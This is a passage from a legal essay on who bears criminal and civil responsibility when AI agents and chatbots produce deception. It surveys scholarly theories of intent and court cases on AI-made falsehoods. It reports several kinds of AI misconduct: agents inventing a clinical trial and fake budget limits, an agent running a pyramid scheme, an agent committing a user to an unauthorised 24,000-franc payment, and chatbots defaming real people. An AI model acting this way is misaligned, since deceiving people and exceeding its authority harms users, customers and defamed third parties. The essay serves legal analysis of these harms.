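If every denial in the supplement example is true, probably nobody could be convicted under existing law, because the deception first appeared in the output of a program that cannot have a guilty mind. Legal scholars disagree about whose intent should count. Some would judge how careful people were instead of what they intended, while others would infer intent from the agent's behaviour or design. Most of them write about civil liability, and several of their arguments are weaker in criminal cases.

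### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook (2026) summarises his argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, manufacturers normally answer for their products because they control how the products behave. A machine that learns may act in ways its maker cannot foresee, so the maker lacks that control and is hard to blame. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

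Krook applies this to crime. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through freelance websites to register a company and run meetings. The user, who finds out weeks later, intended no crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The agent coordinated the crime, but the law does not recognise it as having intent. The hired workers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of. If they did not, no participant both committed the criminal act and had criminal intent.

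A user's lack of intent rules out liability only for offences that require intent. A user who gives an agent payment details, sets no limits and doesn't check on it for weeks may be reckless if they were aware of the risk. The gap in liability is therefore wide for fraud but narrower for offences where recklessness is enough.

### Judging people by reasonable care

In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs create risks without having intentions, so the law should judge the people who make and use them by objective standards. They note that when something has no single human intention behind it, or none at all, courts can either ascribe an intention to it or hold people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Gervais and Nay quote the main steps of this argument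 in *The Phantom Agent*.

A negligence theory lets courts avoid deciding whether an AI agent can have a mental state, and it suits a customer who sues the supplement firm for carelessness. It works less well when the claim requires proof of a mental state, such as scienter or actual malice. A senator defamed by one of the posts would gain little by proving that the firm was careless, because public officials must prove actual malice.

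### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay think it unhelpful to insist that machines cannot have intentions, but they also oppose making AI systems legal persons. They first argue that legal intent has never depended on what a person was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer. Statutes on electronic contracts bind firms to deals their software made unsupervised, and courts convict companies even though companies have no minds.

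On this view, courts use intent to decide who is bound, who is to blame and who bears a risk. Judges already infer purpose from outward signs, such as pursuing a goal persistently and changing methods when blocked. If an agent shows the same signs, a court can treat its conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the person or firm that deployed it.

Gervais and Nay support the claim about agents with two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server while the test environment introduced faults, such as denied file permissions and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times, one instructed to minimise cost and the other to maximise revenue. Neither was told to mislead, yet they invented budget ceilings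 and cost constraints. Gervais and Nay call such misrepresentation a "predictable byproduct" of autonomous strategy. They don't report how often it occurred, and they list high opening offers, which are ordinary bargaining, alongside the invented limits.

They would have courts weigh five factors when deciding whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional:

- **Autonomy:** how far the agent chooses its own methods without human control.
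- **Persistence:** whether it keeps pursuing a goal and adapts to obstacles.
- **Reliance:** whether its designers built it to win people's trust.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can reconstruct why it acted as it did.
- **Context:** whether it works in a high-risk field, such as health care or finance, or with vulnerable people.

The supplement agent would score highly on autonomy, since it supplied the trial on its own, and probably on context, since the posts concern health. A court might then treat the false claim as intentional in a civil suit against the firm. Gervais and Nay accept that the same system could meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law, and they see that flexibility as an advantage.

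Opacity fits poorly with the other factors on the list, because an agent does not look more purposeful when nobody can explain it. Opacity is instead a reason to help claimants who cannot get evidence, and Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against defendants who cannot explain systems they control. In a criminal trial, that would conflict with the prosecution's duty to prove every element.

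For crimes, they reject attributing guilt to the AI system and look instead at the decision to deploy it. A firm that knows its agents tend to misrepresent facts, and releases them without safeguards, may be reckless. They add that declining to test an agent in a high-risk setting may support a finding of wilful blindness. Both findings would be hard to prove. Recklessness requires that the particular manager knew of the risk, and published experiments show only that a manager could have known. Failing to run a test is an omission, which is not enough for wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*.

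### Reading purpose from a system's design

*Operational Agency* uses the goal that people build into an AI system as a proxy for mens rea. Developers often record this goal in writing, for instance in a reward function, the score that training teaches a system to maximise. The paper compares these records to the internal policies from which courts infer a company's purpose. It also treats the system's risk predictions as evidence of what its makers could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. Parties to a lawsuit can demand all of this material before trial. The framework finds no fault if the safeguards were sound and neither reasonable inquiry nor the system's predictions flagged the harm.

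A goal is evidence of mental state only to the extent that it is specific. Developers typically train a language model to predict the next piece of text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Those objectives are the same whether a customer later uses the model for honest advertising or for fraud, so they are not evidence about this fraud. The operator's instructions are better evidence because they are closer to the act. In the supplement example, those instructions are one ambiguous sentence from the manager.

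The paper would use the risk predictions to establish constructive knowledge, meaning what a person ought to have known. Constructive knowledge can support a negligence claim but, after *Sullivan*, not a finding of actual malice.

Australian legal scholar Elise Bant's theory of "systems intentionality" applies specifically to companies. As Krook describes it, a company's state of mind appears in its systems of conduct, policies and practices, so nobody has to find a guilty individual. Krook also quotes reasoning from *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a decision of Australia's highest court, under which the actions of automated processes count as the company's when they arise out of a system that its controlling people authorised.

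This theory fits the supplement firm better than the American rules do. Suppose the firm habitually gives open-ended instructions, uses a checker that never looks up citations and approves posts forty at a time. That system will sooner or later publish invented evidence, and a court could treat the firm's choice to operate this way as its state of mind. But thoughtless people can build the same system as dishonest ones. Complaints that the firm received and ignored would help tell them apart, but they would also be evidence of what particular people knew, which the theory is supposed to make unnecessary. Krook thinks that applying the idea to AI developers would require changes to civil and criminal law.

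### Finding where the agent departed from the plan

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* starts with the log. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom an intention is part of a plan that guides later choices. Users often treat an agent as a partner in a shared plan, so a court can look for the point where the agent's steps left that plan. Yao proposes four questions about each harmful step:

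1. Does the log contain an overall goal that a human set?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Examples are steps that are irreversible, affect third parties or have legal consequences.

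The answers distinguish an unauthorised means from a substituted goal. The *New York Times* reported in March 2026 that a man had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. This was an unauthorised means because he had not authorised the payment, but it served his goal. The chatbot's drift into self-harm content was a substituted goal.

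When an agent uses an unauthorised means, Yao borrows the test that separates employees from independent contractors. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility shifts towards whoever gave the agent dangerous powers without requiring confirmation. When an agent replaces the goal it was given, Yao applies the concept of a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job for private ends and the employer stops being liable. This leaves the agent's developer as the party who may be liable. Because the questions apply to each step separately, an incident such as the agent attack on the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh can change category partway through.

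The clinical trial that the supplement firm's agent invented would probably count as an unauthorised means, because it served the manager's goal. That classification helps the manager in a fraud prosecution, because it implies that the instruction did not call for a lie. It helps the firm less in a civil suit, because the firm set up the agent and chose its permissions.

The second question matters most and is the hardest to answer reliably. Deception can serve almost any goal, so nearly every lie will look like a means to the user's end. The agent's declared subgoals are also model-generated text and need not describe what produced its next step. None of the four questions concerns what any human knew, which is reasonable in a theory of civil liability but leaves the central issue unresolved for a prosecutor.

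Gervais and Nay also disagree with *Acting with AI* about how an agent's discretion affects liability under agency law. Gervais and Nay argue that principals who delegate more discretion should bear more of the risk, because they chose to delegate and often understand the system better than outsiders do. In *Acting with AI*, Yao argues that wide discretion makes the agent resemble an independent contractor, which reduces the user's liability. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different users. Someone who asks a commercial assistant for a speaking slot did not design the assistant and may have little idea how it works. The supplement firm uses its agent for its own marketing and can change the agent's instructions at any time, so their relationship is much closer to employment.

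### Whether the chain of human intention can break

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that deliberate human acts, and therefore human intention, lie behind every AI output. A person must choose an objective before machine learning can begin. Developers then select training data, a deployer chooses the audience and safeguards, and a user writes a prompt. After release, people either monitor the results or fail to. Human intention would be absent only if a system could replace its own goals with ones that owed nothing to earlier human input, and Hilbert says that no existing system can.

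Each person's intention may be more or less specific. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way intends the result of every roll, while someone who makes a fair die chooses only the odds. The maker of the fair die may still be responsible for harm that those odds made foreseeable.

Across five scenarios with four participants each, Krook counts one outcome in which someone is clearly liable, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. The last figure exaggerates the gap in liability. Five of the nine outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which nobody can prosecute under current law, and another concerns a user whom investigators cannot identify, which is a tracing problem. The pyramid scheme is the main remaining example in which the users and developers are known and still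 escape liability.

Hilbert's argument does not defeat that example, because a chain of intentional acts does not amount to an intention to cause whatever results. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". In the pyramid scheme, the user chose the end and the agent's process supplied the means. Anscombe's remark would apply to a supplement manager who saw the invented trial and used it, but not to one who never learned of it.

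Much of the dispute arises because Hilbert and Krook ask different questions. Hilbert asks who should answer for the harm, both morally and in a civil suit, and argues that "functional intent" is enough for tort and agency law, where it suffices that people's deliberate decisions made this kind of output foreseeable. Krook asks whether a prosecutor could prove both the act and the mental state against the same defendant. The supplement manager could therefore deserve blame and owe customers compensation without being guilty of fraud.

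Disagreement remains about people who know how likely a harm is. Hilbert ranks responsibility on the *Model Penal Code*'s scale of culpability, by what each person knew or should have known about the risks. Large providers can know a great deal about them. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, and Hilbert multiplies this by 900 million weekly users to get 630,000 people. By similar arithmetic, a provider could be practically certain that its model will invent medical evidence for somebody this week, which would count as knowledge under the Code.

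Knowing that some user will receive false evidence is different from knowing that this firm will sell pills with it. If courts treated the general knowledge as enough, makers of any mass product would count as knowingly causing every accident that their statistics predict. Hilbert can leave the point open because negligence is often enough for compensation, but a prosecutor who wanted to charge the provider would have to address it.

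### Whether a program's intent could shield people

If a court treats the agent as having intended the lie, the people behind it may say that the intention was not theirs. *Operational Agency* traces this objection to the debate over legal personhood for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that this could create a "legal black hole" that absorbs human responsibility. Nobody could jail an electronic person, and it might have no money to pay its victims.

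Blame can also move between humans without any new legal status. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Gervais and Nay reply that deciding how to attribute conduct is separate from deciding who is a legal person. Treating an agent's conduct as intentional gives the agent no rights and applies only to the legal question at hand. Responsibility stays with the human or company that deployed it. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court treated an algorithm's recommendations as the platform's own expressive conduct. They also note that animals pursue goals, yet the law makes owners and keepers bear the risk without ascribing guilt to the animal. *Operational Agency* replies that its legal fiction is "permeable",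 because courts use the program's goals only as evidence of choices that people made.

These replies work well when a customer sues the firm, because the firm pays either way. They help less when prosecutors charge an individual, such as a manager. Attributing the agent's conduct to the firm does not prove the manager's state of mind, and a defence lawyer could point out that the court itself described the lie as the agent's choice.

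*Acting with AI* also shields the user, whose liability "detaches completely" once an agent has substituted its own goal. This could reward operators for giving agents vague aims and little supervision. Yao's framework limits this by counting broad grants of autonomy and ignored warnings against the operator. California's AB 316 also bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence. Operators might still gain by keeping poor records, so Yao would let courts presume that missing logs were unfavourable to the party that controlled the logging and failed to preserve them.

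## Court decisions on AI-made falsehoods

The cases that have reached court so far are simpler than the supplement example. In some, a person commissioned or posted deceptive material, and the dispute was over what that person intended or had agreed to. In others, a company's chatbot or search tool produced a false statement about a real person or business. In the American cases of this second kind, claimants have to show that someone at the company was at fault, even though no one there had read the statement before the user did.

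### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in a voice like President Biden's. It used one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and asked them to save their vote for the November election. Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls.

Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs voice-cloning software and had not known how Kramer would use the recording. Two Texas firms, Voice Broadcasting Corporation and Life Corporation, handled the calls for Kramer, and Lingo Telecom carried them onto the phone network. The caller ID falsely showed the treasurer of a political committee backing a write-in campaign for Biden, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's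 *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024).

Prosecutors charged Kramer under two statutes. Voter suppression, a felony, means "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter" someone from voting on deceptive or misleading grounds. A lesser offence covers falsely representing oneself as a candidate in a phone call. The charges covered Kramer's own conduct and that of anyone for whom he was legally accountable, so it did not matter that others had made the recording and dialled the numbers. By trial, he faced eleven counts of each offence.

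AI caused none of the difficulties that it causes in the supplement example, because Kramer had ordered the message and knew the voice was fake. The jury had to decide what he was trying to do and whether the statutes covered it. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports Kramer's testimony that he kept getting calls from people using AI in campaigns, was worried about the lack of regulation, and made it his New Year's resolution to send a wake-up call. He remembered thinking of it as his "one good deed this year". His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned. On the impersonation charges, they said that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

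Other facts suggested a different purpose. A caller who wants to warn people about AI has no obvious need to disguise the calls as coming from a local Democrat. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* notes that Kramer had also worked for the campaign of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

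Even if the jurors believed Kramer about his motive, that alone would not have cleared him of suppression, because someone can try to keep voters at home in order to show how easily AI can do it. His testimony helped on that charge only if it made jurors at least doubt that he was trying to keep anyone from voting.

In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict could rest on his purpose, on the status of the primary or on the fact that the call never named Biden. The verdict sets no precedent, so another state could prosecute a similar call under a similar statute without having to distinguish the New Hampshire case.

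The acquittal did not cancel the $6 million civil fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on Kramer in September 2024. Federal law prohibits disguising a caller ID number with intent to defraud or cause harm, so the agency also had to find bad intent, but it did so without a jury and did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kramer, who had ordered the message, told the Associated Press that he would not pay. Lingo Telecom, which delivered it, settled with the agency for $1 million.

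### A meme campaign and a streaming scheme

Douglass Mackey's case involved no AI, but it shows that a shared channel proves little about the people who use it. In the weeks before the 2016 presidential election, Mackey used a pseudonymous Twitter account to post images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. He testified that he had copied the images from an online message board, which would mean that strangers had made them. Other accounts were spreading similar images at the same time.

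Federal prosecutors charged Mackey with conspiring to injure citizens in their right to vote, so they had to prove that he had joined an agreement. Their main evidence was a set of private Twitter groups he belonged to, where other members discussed making and spreading such images. A jury convicted him in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York reversed Mackey's conspiracy conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he saw the messages in which the alleged conspirators made their plans. Posting the images, whatever his intent, did not prove that he had agreed with anyone to do so. The court did not have to decide whether the Constitution protects false statements about how to vote, or whether a statute that did not require an agreement could have covered his posts.

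Under the ruling, a manager's membership in a workspace where AI agents post drafts and warnings all day would not by itself prove that the manager read any of them. And because a person cannot conspire with software, someone who used agents and bots for everything the other group members did in 2016 could not commit this offence.

Michael Smith's case is closer to the supplement example because it involves both AI-generated content and bots. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy. They alleged that he got hundreds of thousands of songs from an AI music company, uploaded them to streaming services and used thousands of automated accounts to play them billions of times. The services paid more than $10 million in royalties, according to the indictment.

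The alleged lie was that people were listening to the songs. The indictment did not depend on the songs being false, so it didn't matter whether anybody knew what a particular song contained. Spreading the plays over so many songs allegedly kept any one of them from attracting attention, and prosecutors can use that design as evidence of intent, much as they used the cancellation rules in *Coscia*. The charges leave open the harder question of how to treat an operator who is honest about the audience when the model invents the content.

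### A false accusation that its reader did not believe

*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia trial court in May 2025, is the leading American ruling in favour of an AI company. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the case. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The answer described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling from the foundation. There was no such accusation, and ChatGPT's answers to further questions contained more invented details. Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's provider.

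The exchange involved only a journalist who asked an honest question and ChatGPT, which gave a false answer. The court first found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as a statement of fact. ChatGPT's replies had included a warning that it could not open the document he had linked to, and OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccurate output. The journalist had a copy of the real complaint, knew that the program sometimes made things up, and worked out within about ninety minutes that the accusation was untrue.

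The court then rejected Walters's argument that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a program it knew could produce falsehoods. The argument failed under both the actual malice and the negligence standards. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone there could have known that this answer would probably be false. Walters also testified that he had suffered no actual damage. The judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side.

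Several parts of that reasoning depend on who the reader was. A customer who searches for a company's name has no court file to check and may never have heard that these systems make things up. The Georgia court also did not have to consider a company that did nothing after being warned about a specific falsehood. Later claimants have based their cases on both points.

### How a warning can supply the knowledge a model lacks

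Actual malice depends on what the people responsible for a publication knew or seriously doubted. No employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so when a chatbot first gives a false answer, normally nobody at the company knows it is false. A warning can change that. Suppose the senator from the supplement example writes to a chatbot company that its product keeps accusing her of taking bribes, and shows that the articles it cites do not exist. An employee who can block the accusation reads the letter, checks the articles and does nothing. If the chatbot repeats the accusation the following week, a responsible person at the company knows it is false and is letting it go out.

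When a model makes a false statement and an employee knows it is false, the decision to leave the system unchanged links the employee's knowledge to the statement. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* reasoned similarly about errors that a programmer discovers after launch.

Courts usually measure fault at the time of publication, as Quinn Emanuel points out, so a company's refusal to correct an old answer after a warning does not prove that it knew the answer was false when the user received it. But a chatbot publishes afresh every time it answers, so claimants may be able to show that it repeated the falsehood after the company was warned, which people suing over a printed article usually cannot do.

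The warning also has to reach the people responsible for the publication. Under *Sullivan*, a letter in the legal department's inbox may be no better evidence of knowledge than the unread articles in the newspaper's files were.

A complaint does not prove that the complainant is right. American courts have long accepted that a newspaper need not believe a person's denial of a story, since guilty people deny things too. AI companies benefit less from that rule, because a newspaper has a reporter and sources to weigh against the denial, while an AI company may find that the only support for the accusation is the model's own text.

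The hardest problem is that the false statements change, so a provider warned about an invented assault conviction does not learn that the model will later invent a shooting. Warnings would be almost useless if courts required notice of the exact statement. But if notice that the model sometimes makes things up were enough, every provider would have knowledge of every error, and the court in *Walters* rejected something very like that. The most workable rule would treat notice as covering further accusations of the same kind against the same person. An employee who knows that the system has repeatedly invented crimes for one man has good reason to doubt the next crime it attributes to him, and serious doubt is enough for actual malice. No American court has yet settled how similar the statements must be.

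### What Starbuck still has to prove

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has taken the warning theory further than anyone else. He first sued Meta over a chatbot that had falsely placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and alleged that Meta ignored his complaints. They settled in August 2025 without a court ruling on the theory, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

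Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge set out his allegations, which she had to assume were true at that stage. By his account, he found in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive and one of its chief scientists, and an employee contacted him the same day. He complained publicly again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

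Starbuck is suing over 22 statements, all made after those letters. The first five date from 14 August, two days after the second letter, and the last from 17 October. He alleges that Google's AI tools said several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as about Bard, but in the opinion the Bard statements are only background, offered as evidence of what Google already knew.

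Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. Both sides accepted for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. Google relied heavily on *Walters*. She said the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including unrebutted expert evidence about the disclaimers, whereas Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer and nobody had shown her what users saw. Unlike Walters, Starbuck also alleged that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him and that it had received warnings before the statements appeared.

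Starbuck bases his claim of deliberate engineering on a Google chatbot's own statements. He says it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he cannot call the chatbot a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on it when it suits him. Adams called the theory "sensational" but let the allegation stand because it was at least possible that the system could examine its own design. The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, considers the admissions red herrings and not evidence of the facts. That seems right, because a chatbot asked why it keeps defaming someone will make up a plausible confession as readily as a plausible crime. Such an exact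 user count is also the kind of detail these systems make up.

Volokh takes the warnings more seriously. He thinks that if Google's executives and lawyers knew of the false statements and Google kept publishing them, that might be enough for actual malice, because the company's knowledge matters, not the AI's.

The ruling was an easy one to win. In Delaware a complaint survives if success is reasonably conceivable, and Adams stressed that this means possible, not probable. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, call the state's pleading rules unusually permissive. To win at trial, Starbuck still has to prove several things that the judge left for later:

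1. **What the letters said.** Neither side gave them to the court, which did not know whether they identified any of the 22 statements.
2. **Who at Google knew.** Actual malice must be "brought home" to the individuals responsible for the publication. The judge would not assume that the legal department was the wrong place to send a warning, because building and running these tools is a team effort, but she did not find that it was the right one.
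3. **That those people could have acted and chose not to.** Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could fix the problem. She found no binding case that required this in a complaint, but the question will matter at trial, because staff who tried and failed to stop the statements would look careless at worst.
4. **That other people received the statements.** Starbuck says that a woman asked him about assault allegations from a "biography" that Google's AI had generated, and that a stranger believed he had joined the Capitol riot. His lawyer conceded that both would probably have to be named and questioned under oath.
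5. **That readers could reasonably have taken them as fact,** despite whatever disclaimers Google can show they saw.

Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so it can still dispute that later. The opinion does not mention Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for what others post. Quinn Emanuel treats its application to AI output as unsettled, while Volokh and Bambauer argue that it does not protect content the AI itself generates.

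### Warnings that the company answered

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, has a similar case against Google in federal court in Chicago. In May 2025, AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence, and later as serving it for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog report on the court filings, reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, a higher standard than Delaware's, so being allowed to proceed there is slightly better evidence that a complaint is strong.

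Keene, too, must prove actual malice, because he is a limited public figure. His amended complaint of 14 October relies on Google having been told of the falsehood. He says he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. If he can prove the apology, he will have a reply from Google acknowledging the falsehood, which Starbuck has not yet shown.

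The similarity problem affects how useful the later statements are to Keene. According to him, an Overview again said on 15 June 2026 that he was serving a life sentence. This is his best evidence because it is close to the falsehood he complained about in May 2025. In July and September, other Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a former "drug-dealing kingpin". His earlier complaints may not have made anyone at Google aware of those claims. The claims may also be harder to prove false because Keene was in prison before he worked with the FBI, although he says he never sold guns and was not a kingpin.

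According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued in a January brief that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as statements of fact because of their disclaimers. Durkin found that whether a disclaimer appeared at all was a disputed question of fact. Google had not answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it, and Keene's allegations remain unproven.

### A business that lost customers

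Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 after an AI Overview included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. According to the company's complaint, the sources cited beside the summary did not support the claim. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking between $110 million and $210 million.

A private claimant generally has to prove only negligence, so Wolf River may not need to find an employee who knew the claim was false. It could instead show that a reasonable company would have had better safeguards against inventing lawsuits, though *Walters* suggests that evidence of ordinary industry precautions can defeat that argument. If a court decides that the statement concerned a public matter, Wolf River might have to meet the higher standard of actual malice to recover presumed damages,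 which compensate for harm to reputation without proof of a specific loss. Its cancelled contracts therefore matter as losses it can document.

The only reported ruling in the case so far is procedural. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. The judge did not rule on fault, the effect of disclaimers or what readers of an AI Overview are entitled to assume.

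### Google's own words

A German court got to the question of responsibility much faster because the claimants sought an order to stop, which did not require proof of what anyone at Google knew. In January 2026, Google displayed AI Overviews stating that a Munich publisher was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and kept changing its name. They appeared when users searched for the publisher's name with the German word for a fraud scheme, a search Google's autocomplete had suggested. The system had apparently confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated firms.

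The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not handle the complaint at that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted the injunction on 28 May, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, but refused a few of the prohibitions the publishers had asked for.

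Google had argued that it was only a search engine showing other people's information. Under German law, a search engine is generally liable for third-party content only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google said the letter and the form had not shown one, because it could not tell whether the publishers were connected to the other firms. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) describes why the judges disagreed. The overview was a self-contained answer with its own structure, and some of its claims appeared in none of the pages it cited. Google alone controls the algorithms. If Google had counted as a mere intermediary, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because no website had made the false connections.

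The judges therefore treated the overviews as Google's own content. So they held that Google was responsible even without a warning, though they noted that it had received two. They gave little weight to the label saying AI had produced the text. German media law takes account of people who read only the front page, and such readers have no reason to check a complete answer against the links beside it. The Georgia court, by contrast, had judged ChatGPT's answer from the position of one unusually well-informed journalist.

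The Munich ruling decides who made a statement, a question like the one in *Janus*, but not whether the speaker had scienter, such as knowledge that the statement was false. If an American court adopted its reasoning, a claimant would have established that Google was the speaker, but a public figure would still have to prove actual malice. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court described an AI's opinion as the result of an algorithm rather than anybody's conviction.

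Evidence from the same case bears on whether companies can act on warnings. In opposing the injunction, Google told the court that the disputed text had disappeared after a revision through machine learning, and that later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. An American claimant could use similar evidence to show that a company can correct a false answer once someone there decides to, although the evidence would be weaker if the answer had improved without anyone intervening.

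The injunction is a preliminary order from a court of first instance, and Google said in June that it would appeal. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, but found the overview in that case accurate when read in full. Neither ruling deals with a firm that runs an agent on another company's model. The Munich judges relied on Google both offering the feature and controlling the technology. In the supplement example, the firm offers the feature, but the model's provider controls most of the technology. The firm would probably still count as the speaker, since the posts appear in its name.

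### The cases compared

| Case | Chain | State of mind at issue | Main evidence | Outcome | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer (New Hampshire) | Consultant, magician using voice-cloning software, two call firms, phone carrier | Knowingly attempting to deter voters, and knowingly posing as a candidate | Admission that he arranged the calls, false caller ID, his testimony that he meant to warn about AI | Acquittal on all counts in June 2025. A $6 million civil fine remained | Whether jurors believed him, or accepted the legal arguments instead |
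| Mackey (federal, New York) | Unknown image makers, Mackey's account, other accounts. No AI | Knowingly joining an agreement | His posts and his membership of private groups | Conviction reversed in July 2025 | Whether an offence without an agreement could cover false voting instructions |
| Smith (federal, New York) | AI music supplier, Smith, bot listeners, streaming services | Intent to defraud | Alleged use of bots and the spreading of plays across many songs | Charged in September 2024 | Liability where the model, not the operator, is the source of the lie |
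| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | Journalist, ChatGPT | Actual malice or negligence | Warnings to the user, the user's own scepticism, expert evidence of precautions | Judgment for OpenAI in May 2025 | Unwarned readers and ignored complaints |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | Users, Google's AI tools | Actual malice | Public complaints, two letters, the chatbot's "admissions" | Motion to dismiss denied in July 2026 | Almost everything, including who at Google knew what |
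| *Keene v. Google* (federal, Illinois) | Searchers, AI Overviews | Actual malice | Complaints from May 2025, alleged private apology, a repeated claim a year later | Proceeding in part since September 2026 | Whether notice of one falsehood covers different ones |
| Wolf River Electric (Minnesota) | Searchers, AI Overviews | Probably negligence | Unsupported citations, cancelled contracts | Returned to state court in January 2026 | Fault and damages |
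| Publishers v. Google (Munich) | Searchers, AI Overviews | None required for an injunction | Claims found in no cited source, two notices | Injunction in May 2026. Google said it would appeal | Whether higher courts agree, and how the reasoning applies to agents |

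## Prompts and chat logs as evidence of intent

When a chatbot falsely says that a stranger committed a crime, its provider can say that no employee typed anything about that person, but the supplement firm's manager did type a prompt. A prompt log is often the record in a pipeline that comes closest to a written statement of someone's goal. Lawyers have begun to use these records in fraud, arson, murder and contract cases, with mixed results.

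### How a log reaches court

Investigators often find chats among a suspect's belongings. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, the former chair of a publicly traded company, with securities fraud, wire fraud and other offences. FBI agents searched his home and took items including 31 documents recording his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, according to Jones Day (2026).

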